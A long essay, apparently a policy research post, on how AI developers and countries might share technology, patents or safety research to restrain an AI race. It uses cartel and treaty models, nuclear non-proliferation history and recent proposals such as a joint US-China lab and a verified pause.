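If the club is meant to slow AI down, it is hardly a failure when members do little research. In Gan's model, sharing slows AI because labs cut their capability research when they keep so little of the gain. Low effort becomes a problem when members are unequal, since a lab that makes most of the discoveries may tire of supplying everyone else. Hiding results is worse, because it restores the private lead that sharing was supposed to remove. A member that leaves can use everyone else's work to build a lead.

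Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. A club likewise has to keep its members from leaving and get those who stay to share what they owe.

### Why stable groups tend to be small

The usual test of whether a group will hold together comes from the study of cartels. In the model of d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, some firms in an industry produce less to push up the price, while the firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at that price. Let πd(*k*) be what each member earns when the cartel has *k* members, and πc(*k*) what each outsider earns. The cartel is stable if

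πc(*k* − 1) ≤ πd(*k*) and πd(*k* + 1) ≤ πc(*k*).

The first condition means that no member would gain by leaving, and the second that no outsider would gain by joining.

In a cartel, outsiders always earn more than members, because they get the high price without cutting their output. d'Aspremont and colleagues quote the economist George Stigler, who wrote that firms will give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". A cartel can still be stable, because a firm that leaves lowers the price it hoped to get.

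In one worked example, the only stable cartel has three members, however many more firms the industry has. Under the example's demand and cost curves, five firms would each earn 125 without a cartel. If three of them form one, each member earns 137 and would earn 136 if it left, while each outsider earns 151 and would earn 149 if it joined. No firm therefore has a reason to join or leave, although each would earn 167 if all five joined.

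Labs that slow down face a similar problem, because the labs that don't slow down also benefit from the reduced risk. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem among countries, which have no court that can force them to keep a treaty. He found that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

A chapter published by the FAO, the United Nations food agency, works through one of Barrett's examples, in which ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Every unit cut anywhere is worth 10 to each country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/8. Countries that sign the treaty choose their cuts to maximise their combined benefit, while each of the others maximises its own.

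| Countries in the treaty | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country loses nothing by joining, since it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members and achieves only 12% of the possible gain. In other versions of the model, many countries may sign, but only when full cooperation would barely improve on no cooperation. The same could be true of SAIL, whose founders agreed to share patents they could easily spare.

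An AI club has two advantages over a climate treaty: there are only a few frontier developers, and the club can stop sharing its findings with a member that leaves, whereas a country that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from the others' emissions cuts. In Barrett's example, a country that leaves a treaty of *k* members gains 200(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3), which is 1,600 with five members and 12,600 with ten. If all five labs in a small industry belonged to a club, each would get 5,000 from their joint restraint, and findings worth another 1,600 to each lab would be enough to keep them all in. With ten labs, each would get 20,000 from restraint, but the findings would have to be worth 12,600 to each.

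This assumes that a lab loses the findings when it leaves. In fact it loses only the future ones.

### How quickly a club must catch a cheat

Suppose a member that shares everything earns 10 per period. A member that takes the others' findings but secretly withholds its own earns 14 per period for *L* periods, until the club finds out and expels it, and 6 per period after that. Each member values earnings in the next period at a fraction δ of what the same earnings would be worth now.

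Sharing is then worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, and withholding is worth

[14(1 − δ^*L*) + 6δ^*L*] / (1 − δ).

So sharing pays if 10 ≥ 14 − 8δ^*L*, which means

δ^*L* ≥ 0.5.

If δ is 0.9, the club can take up to six periods to catch the cheat, since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48.

Now suppose that the expelled member keeps what it has learned and earns 9 instead of 6. The condition becomes 10 ≥ 14 − 5δ^*L*, or

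δ^*L* ≥ 0.8,

and the club has only two periods. How much time it has in practice depends on how fast the knowledge goes out of date. If the expelled member earns 9 for four periods and 6 after that, the club has five periods. AI methods tend to age quickly, which helps, provided the expelled lab can't replace them with good ideas of its own.

A major discovery makes cheating much harder to deter. If hiding one is worth 30 a period instead of 14, the club has to catch the cheat within one period, and even that isn't enough if the cheat keeps its knowledge.

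The same is true when members think the race is nearly over. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each period that somebody wins and the earnings stop for everyone. The next period's earnings then count for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 as much as this period's. The club has two periods instead of six if expelled members lose the knowledge, and can't deter cheating at all if they keep it.

This assumes that the club would carry out its threat. When a lab has hidden an important finding, the other members want its findings more than anyone else's, so they might prefer to forgive it. Barrett's second model, in which countries meet repeatedly, allows for this. In that model, a treaty is self-enforcing only if the countries that have to punish a cheat wouldn't rather agree to start again. This kind of treaty, too, achieves little among many countries.

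### How hidden progress undermines restraint

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rivals can hold back only if racing is dangerous enough, and their formulas show how dangerous it has to be. An all-out race runs at speed 1, and safety advances at a fixed, slower speed *g*. When a firm advances at full speed, its progress raises its own profits at a rate α and reduces its rival's at a smaller rate β.

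Take the simplest case, in which the danger is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, and suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. There are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms race and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone.
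- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. When both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If the danger is below this level, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. A firm's own extra speed adds (1 − *g*)α to its profit growth, whatever its rival does. If the danger is above this level, a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two levels, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

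Suppose α is 1 a year, β is 0.8 and safety advances at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then 0.1 and 0.5 a year, or roughly a 10% and a 39% chance of disaster in each year that AI is ahead of safety. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would halve. So faster safety research makes firms more willing to hold back, even though it makes racing less dangerous.

In the middle range, a leader's best choice can depend heavily on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small advantage lets its rival catch up, after which both pace themselves forever. If the leader expected the rival to keep racing after catching up, it would do better to race from the start. But the difference is only about 1.5% of its payoff, so a small change in the firms' circumstances could change the decision.

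The firms in this version see each other's progress immediately. Real developers use new models internally before releasing them, and the longer they delay release, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival notices.

With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 30% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which two firms can still sustain restraint:

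| Chance of disaster in each year that AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Restraint is impossible at any lag |
| 11% | 3 months |
| 14% | 7 months |
| 18% | 14 months |
| 26% | 30 months |
| 39% or more | Any lag |

The growth rates are invented, so the figures in months are only illustrative. Still, the lag matters most when the danger is moderate, as many AI researchers seem to think it is.

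A club could shorten the lag, because members that share their findings honestly also learn how far ahead the others are. But a member that hides its findings also hides its progress. It can also combine its secret work with everything the other members have told it, an advantage that a cheat in Fudenberg and Koh's model lacks.

### What a club could do about it

A grant-back clause requires anyone who uses a club's technology to license any improvements back to the club. Most of the New Deal pools had a similar rule for later patents. The clause makes hiding an improvement a breach of contract, but it doesn't help the club detect a training method that never leaves a lab's data centre. Even if the club discovered it, the lab could argue that the method wasn't based on the club's technology.

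A club could also write licences that lapse when a member leaves. This works well for patents, since the leaver would have to stop using the inventions or risk a lawsuit. It works less well for model weights, because the club would have to prove that no copy survived. It hardly works for know-how, since a lab's employees would remember what they had learned. In the example above, a lapse would reduce the leaver's earnings from 9 towards 6, but probably not all the way.

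Under its licence with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026) traced the clause from 2019 and reported that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. A club's exit clause would be triggered by a member leaving rather than by AGI, but it too could be dropped if the club's most powerful members found it inconvenient. A harsh exit clause might also deter labs from joining.

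Audits would shorten the time a member can withhold knowledge before being caught, and they needn't be very good. With δ at 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of catching a withholder each period is enough to make sharing more profitable than withholding if expulsion takes the knowledge away. If the expelled member earns 9, the chance needs to be four in nine.

Inspectors would have difficulty detecting withheld insights, since an insight might exist only in one researcher's head. If a member's AI is better than you would expect from the shared findings, the member may be hiding something, or it may just have more chips. Inspectors who see every lab's secrets could also leak them.

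Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, could work inside each company and track its progress before release. This would be easier than checking whether a member had shared everything, because the evaluator would need to establish only how capable the company's AI is. It would also do more to reassure rivals about the pace of development than to show whether a member was holding back.

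Under staged disclosure, members swap findings in instalments, and each stops if the other does. Suppose two labs have ten findings each. For every finding shared, the lab that receives it gains 5 and the lab that shares it loses 3 in competitive advantage. If they swap everything at once, a lab that takes the other's findings and shares none avoids losing 30. If they swap one at a time, a lab that withholds its first finding avoids losing only 3 before the other lab stops, and it misses nine more swaps that would each have brought it a net gain of 2.

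When two labs swap findings in stages, neither has a reason to be honest about the last one, and if both expect cheating at the end, they have less reason to be honest before it. So the method needs labs that always expect to have something more to swap. It is also hard for a lab to divide one big discovery into ten parts. And the more members protect themselves from one another by staging, the slower they share and the more reason they have to race. In Gan's calibration, even a three-month delay gives labs a reason to race.

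Under joint ownership, a company owned by all the members would hold the findings, and any member that cheated or left would forfeit its shares. In the earlier case where an expelled member earns 9, sharing is no longer more profitable than cheating if the club takes six periods to catch a cheat. It becomes more profitable again if the cheat also forfeits shares worth at least 25 when caught. That is two and a half periods of an honest member's earnings, which doesn't seem an impossible value for the shares.

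The shares are more promising than a lapsing licence because they don't require anyone to forget anything. Their main weakness is that a lab with a big enough breakthrough will give them up. The contract also has to address patents explicitly, because under American law each co-owner can use a jointly owned patent without paying the others unless they have agreed otherwise. And the members would have to agree on how many shares each contribution deserves, which a lab with a better training method and one with better data could argue about at length.

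### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes a promise that goes further than any of these clauses would require. If any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" gets close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

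*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the Charter doesn't explain what makes a project value-aligned and contains no measurable criteria for when the promise applies. The other project would presumably also have to accept the help.

Another problem is that the company that would have to give up also decides when to do so. OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chances, probably without seeing the rival's latest internal models, and admit that the rival was ahead. If OpenAI and a rival each had a 60% chance of success within two years, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it was in front and carry on.

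OpenAI's promise could end the race just before its most dangerous stretch if rivals believed it. But it could also make the race more intense before then, because the first lab to reach the trigger would get OpenAI's help and no longer have to compete with it. The condition that the project must be safety-conscious would limit this effect only if OpenAI applied it strictly.

The promise still exists in writing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the change, welcomed this as a renewed commitment but noted that the promise isn't in the new company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to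 be legally binding.

*Our principles*, a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), omits the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could carry on competing once those problems were solved. The Charter still contained the promise in June, so OpenAI seems to have stopped emphasising it without withdrawing it.

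On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A leading company can accept a common limit more easily than a promise to step aside, because the limit doesn't require it to help a rival win. But each lab would still need to know that the others weren't secretly exceeding the limit.

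## Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

In a club, every member shares its findings and continues its research. A leader could instead offer a laggard some of its technology in exchange for giving up the most dangerous line of research. Countries made roughly this bargain over nuclear weapons in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out when a trade of technology for restraint would hold between two countries racing to develop AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they aren't making bombs.

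### How the bargain works

In the model, two countries build up a stock of ordinary AI discoveries, and one starts ahead. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Each period has three steps:

1. Each country decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A country that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that hurts both countries.
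3. The country that is ahead decides how many of its discoveries to give to the other.

A discovery is worth *v* per period to a country that has it alone. If both countries have it, each gets *v*/2, so a leader that shares a discovery loses as much as the laggard gains. Once one country reaches transformative AI, it gets a prize every period from then on, and the other suffers a loss.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader ever fails to hand over a discovery, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and both go back to racing.

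The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of technology the leader has already tested, without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

### Why technology can work when cash doesn't

The leader could offer money instead. But a laggard that gets a single large payment can take it and race anyway.

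Regular payments have a different problem. A laggard that does no research and receives no technology falls further behind with each of the leader's discoveries. Its threat to resume racing gets weaker, so the leader becomes less willing to pay.

Suppose the laggard would give up by itself once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would then stop compensating it at that point. A laggard four discoveries behind would see that the compensation was about to end, so it would start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would expect this and stop compensating it at four, which would give the laggard a reason to race at three. The same reasoning applies to every smaller gap, so neither country would agree to the deal in the first place.

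Sharing avoids this because the gap never grows, so the laggard's threat stays as effective as it was at the start. Stafford and Trager found that this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. When discoveries are slow, the leader may keep paying for long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases only cash works. Cash also makes a later race less likely if something unexpected ends the deal, because the laggard will have fallen behind, whereas sharing technology would have kept it able to race.

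### How far behind the laggard has to be

If ordinary discoveries aren't worth much, a deal is easier when the leader is far ahead, because a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out with or without one.

If discoveries are worth more, the laggard will do research even with no hope of winning, just to have the discoveries. A leader that is far ahead then has only one reason to share, which is to prevent the laggard's failures. If it broke the deal, the laggard would make discoveries about as fast as the leader would have handed them over. The leader would stay one discovery further ahead, which is worth *v*/2 a period. If the laggard's failures would cost it *f* a period on average, the leader keeps its side of the deal only when

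*f* ≥ *v*/2.

When *f* is smaller than that, only the fear of losing can make the leader share, so the laggard has to be fairly close. But a laggard that is too close would rather try to win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

In their example, a country that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 a period, and one country's research causes failures that cost each side 0.25 a period on average. The winner gains 1 a period, the loser loses 4, and both discount the future by 5% a period. Solving the model with these values shows how much each country gains by keeping the deal instead of starting a race, in units of one period's research cost:

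| Discoveries the laggard is behind | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | 3.3 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | The deal holds |
| 3 | 5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

Surprisingly, lower stakes would make a deal harder here. If the loser lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer one. Even if the laggard were just one discovery behind, the leader would gain 1.2 by breaking its promise.

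The deal does more to make the race safer than to slow it. Only one country causes failures instead of two, but the leader does as much research as before. With a gap of two, transformative AI takes 25 periods on average under the deal and about 23.5 in a race, a delay of about 6%.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when two rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could therefore add to the danger. But between very hostile rivals, the shared risk can fall if a laggard that is already close catches up.

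### What happens when one side can't see the other

Stafford and Trager also tried two versions of the model that allow secrecy. In one, the laggard can do research without the leader knowing, but using what it finds or having a failure would reveal the research. In some cases the laggard still gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share. But if transformative AI is many periods away, or failures are likely or damaging, the laggard does better by keeping its promise, because it gets the leader's discoveries either way and saves the cost of research.

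In the other version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader promises to share one discovery every few periods. If the leader has a long run of bad luck, the laggard may catch up, leaving the leader with nothing to share. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal may collapse even if the leader hasn't cheated. The deal can still be worth making if ordinary discoveries are moderately common and valuable, and transformative AI is unlikely to come soon.

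These results are encouraging, but in each version only one country lacks information. When all AI developers work in secret, their situation is closer to the case Fudenberg and Koh studied, in which hidden progress makes restraint harder for both sides.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of countries with nuclear weapons could grow enormously within ten years. Today nine countries have them, although about 40 could build them.

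Stafford and Trager think the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is part of the reason. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 that the treaty should ban the transfer of weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and wanted something in return.

The superpowers revised the treaty. Under Article III, inspections must not hamper peaceful nuclear work. In Article IV, all parties promise to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

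The gap results fit this history fairly well. In 1958 American intelligence judged that several countries could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had a reason to make concessions. Most other countries were far enough from a bomb to prefer help with reactors. India and Israel were very close, and neither has ever joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some capable countries joined, but those under American protection had another reason to do without a bomb.

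#### Was civilian help really the price of restraint?

Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping the treaty's members when it ratified the treaty, and that it also helped some countries that did not join. Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*. He found that suppliers mainly used the agreements for strategic reasons, such as strengthening ties with friendly countries, with very little sign that they were trying to prevent the spread of weapons.

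But most major suppliers changed their policy after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to Rebecca Gibbons, whom Stafford and Trager also cite, these suppliers began to help only countries that had joined non-proliferation agreements, and some countries joined to get that help. The exchange that the treaty promised in 1968 probably took effect only after suppliers saw the danger of helping everyone.

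#### Did civilian help spread weapons?

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. The Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his later book lists American help to Iran, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian help to Iraq. None of those three countries ended up with a bomb, so they are better evidence that help encourages countries to seek one than that it helps them succeed.

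Other scholars disagreed with Fuhrmann, including Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), who responded in the same journal in *Correspondence*. Kroenig's own research had focused on sensitive assistance, which is much closer to bomb-making than a training course is. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that the link is overstated, although it grants that a nuclear energy programme makes a country technically more able to build weapons. A country that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor, so help and weapons would go together even if the help made no difference. A country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment also has more to lose if its suppliers catch it cheating.

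Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann's 2009 study also found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. So the promise of restraint and the technology shared in exchange may have had opposite effects. Nobody can say with much confidence which effect was larger, because nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs without the treaty.

The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, admits the system has failed to stop several countries. He still calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

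Even if the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, it is weak evidence that sharing technology would slow an AI race. The treaty restrained the countries that were behind, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads until the late 1980s. It also relied on a distinction between reactors and bombs that inspectors could more or less check. An AI model that can help design medicines may also be able to help design weapons, so a leader in AI would find it harder to share only the safe capabilities.

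### The Baruch Plan

The United States had made a more ambitious proposal in 1946. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines. Any country that broke the rules would face penalties that no government could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the system was working.

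The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and hand over its mines while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans had then broken the deal, the Soviets would have been in a worse position to build their own bomb. The plan would have removed the threat to resume racing, which makes the leader keep its side of the deal in Stafford and Trager's model. The Soviet Union was only three years from a bomb, so it may have been too close to accept any deal. The two governments distrusted each other so deeply that a different order might have failed too.

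Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) reviewed the nuclear debates of 1944 to 1951. It found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology seems to threaten human survival, but that support didn't produce an agreement in 1946.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose a modern version of joint ownership. They think neither country would agree to give up advanced AI, because its civilian uses will be worth even more than its military ones. Building fewer missiles frees money for schools, whereas giving up AI means losing the cures and wealth that a country expects from it.

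AI is easier to share than missiles because a finished model costs almost nothing to copy. If each country gave the other its best model, neither could get ahead. Goldstein and Salib recognize that a mere promise to do this wouldn't be credible, because a country could keep its best model secret and share a worse one.

One proposal would merge a leading American company and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best AI laboratory in the world. Both governments would direct their AI investments to it. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power for running models, since a country with 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model would still be far weaker.

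The merger answers the objection about secret models only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of every other project. Either government could secretly run a second laboratory that used everything the joint one discovered. The joint laboratory would start with a big advantage in money and talent, but each country would still need some way to check how the other was using its chips.

The leader would also find these terms much harder to accept than those in Stafford and Trager's bargain, which let it keep its lead and reach transformative AI first. The United States would have to give up its lead and a large part of its advantage in computing power. It might agree if it feared losing the race or feared an accident in China, but a country confident of winning would probably refuse.

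The laboratory isn't meant to slow AI down either. Goldstein and Salib promise that both countries could enjoy AI "without losing momentum", and they count the exchange of ideas between American and Chinese researchers as a benefit. Like a club that shares discoveries and sets its research budget jointly, the laboratory could go faster than either rival would alone. It might also take more care, because neither country would have to worry about the other winning the race. Which effect would be larger depends on how dangerous the two governments thought AI was.

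### Deals in which the leader slows down too

A leader that stops making discoveries can't trade technology for restraint for long. If it pauses when it is two discoveries ahead, the laggard will have caught up once the leader has shared both, and the leader will have nothing left to offer. So a deal to pause the frontier needs something other than Stafford and Trager's bargain to sustain it.

*Introducing Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) proposes an agreement that relies on inspections. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. They would raise a common limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. The AI Futures Project thinks China would agree partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie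 would improve its position.

Plan A would also make nearly all AI research public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). An admirer of the idea concedes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that governments would have to force companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead.

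*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long such a pause could last. In its illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes this long because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, which run out as the follower gets closer. If the follower breaks the agreement, the leader has to notice and respond within those 12 months.

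Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time a cheating country would need to catch up shrinks every month. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Once that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months in the example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, neither country would have a reason to start one.

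Plan A's pause is supposed to last about five years. Controlling the supply of chips would lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up in Gan's model, but losing the American lead would shorten it. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Countries that are too similar therefore pose the same difficulty in Gan's model as in Stafford and Trager's, though for a different reason. Sharing technology could make this worse by narrowing the gap between them.

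The countries would also have to agree on what to ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A contains no procedure for settling disputes over this. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Such AI would be very valuable commercially, but it would also undermine the safety tests that regulators rely on. Someone would have to decide whether this work counts as dangerous research.

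In September, the US and China agreed to hold what they call a Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

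Trump and Xi left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described new American restrictions on chips. For now, the United States is trying to stay ahead by withholding technology from China rather than offering it in exchange for restraint.

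### Sharing the benefits with everyone else

Leaders could also make an offer to countries that are further behind than China. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to speed up other countries' access to the benefits of AI. Some people support this to reduce poverty, and others to give poorer countries more control over their own technology. Leading countries might also do it strategically, for instance by reserving the benefits for countries that follow safety rules.

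The most practical offer is access to finished AI systems, which run on the owner's computers and answer requests over the internet. The owner can cut off a country that breaks the rules. But a country learns little about building AI systems by using them, so it would have no way to retaliate if the owner cut it off unfairly. Access therefore has the same weakness as cash in Stafford and Trager's model, and so does a share of AI companies' profits.

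Sharing chips, data and training methods would leave the recipient country better able to build its own AI. That would give the leader a reason to keep its promises, but Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities and intensify competition between developers. The forms of sharing that are safest for the leader therefore give it the least reason to keep its promises.

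An offer also has to include something the country couldn't get otherwise. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. If companies sell AI to everyone because it is profitable, a promise of access won't persuade the country to hold back much.

Most countries have little restraint to offer in return, since they couldn't join the race soon even if they wanted to. Plan A would give other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth for following its rules, but *Introducing Plan A* says this isn't strictly necessary because no other country could do much with AI. Such a promise would last only as long as the countries leading the race wanted to keep it. They might have other reasons to keep it, such as winning allies and customers, but Fuhrmann found that nuclear suppliers with similar motives weren't trading technology for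 restraint.

The offer makes more sense for countries that could join the race within a few years. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies were already trying to reach the frontier in January 2025. Those countries might accept common safety rules in exchange for chips and access, and the leaders would have a reason to keep supplying them.

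## Sharing safety research without sharing capabilities

Developers who won't share their capability findings might still share safety research. Members of a safety club would share findings that make AI less likely to cause harm, but keep to themselves the discoveries that give them a lead. Rivals should find this easier to accept than a full intellectual property club, but they would still be competing to be first. A safety club would therefore probably make an AI race safer without slowing it much, and might even speed it up a little.

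### Why labs do too little safety research

Suppose, as in Gan's model, that a catastrophe at any of three labs would leave all of them with nothing, and that each lab adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard. One lab could make a safety finding that cuts the hazard by a fifth at any lab that uses it. If it keeps the finding private, the total hazard falls by 0.02, which raises every lab's expected payoff by about 2%. If it shares the finding and the other two labs use it, the total hazard falls by 0.06 and every lab's expected payoff rises by about 6%.

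So the lab gains by giving the finding away, because a disaster at a rival would hurt it too. Sharing also makes more research worth doing. If producing the finding would reduce the lab's expected payoff by 4%, the lab should do the research only if the other labs will use it.

Labs would still do too little safety research. If the finding costs 10%, no lab will pay for it alone, although the three together would gain 18%. If it costs 4% and any of them could make the finding, each would rather wait for another to pay. The labs also don't count the benefit to the public. A club could require each member to do a minimum amount of safety research, though it would be hard to check that the research was any good.

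A lab loses more by sharing a capability finding than by sharing a safety finding. In Gan's calibration, a month's head start is worth about 2.5% of a lab's expected payoff, and the lab gives up that head start when it shares a capability finding. Sharing a safety finding doesn't reduce the lab's lead unless the finding also helps rivals go faster. It can hurt the lab's reputation, for instance if the finding is a serious flaw in the lab's own product. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers might allow such research to be shared with other labs even when they wouldn't allow it to be made public.

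Some safety findings are also too dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to help make a weapon. A safety club has to keep these from people who would misuse them, but it has little reason to keep them from other labs. By Buchanan's rule, the club should keep admitting labs until the risk of a leak outweighs the extra safety.

### Can safety research be separated from capability research?

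Labs can share safety research without losing their lead only if it doesn't also make AI more capable. Training from human feedback was safety research that also made AI more capable. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model, researchers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the researchers then adjust the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

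Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, which is what customers pay for. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. A club that shared the method as safety research would also have given every member a better product. To avoid that, it would have had to treat the method as capability research and withhold a useful safety method.

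Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use human feedback as their example of safety research with such a side effect. They examined four areas in which countries such as the United States and China might work together:

| Area | Could it improve a rival's AI? | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a developer used | Rarely, because it checks claims about a system without improving it | Inspectors could learn secrets about hardware, and a rival could build in a hidden way to cheat |
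| Protocols, such as common standards for reporting accidents | Hardly at all, because they mostly write down what everyone already knows | A country could push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as testing software or a shared computing cluster | Yes, because researchers could reuse it for capability research | A rival could tamper with it or use it to cause harm |
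| Evaluations, such as tests of what a model can do | Sometimes, through methods for getting the best performance out of a model | Tests of hacking skills could reveal national secrets |

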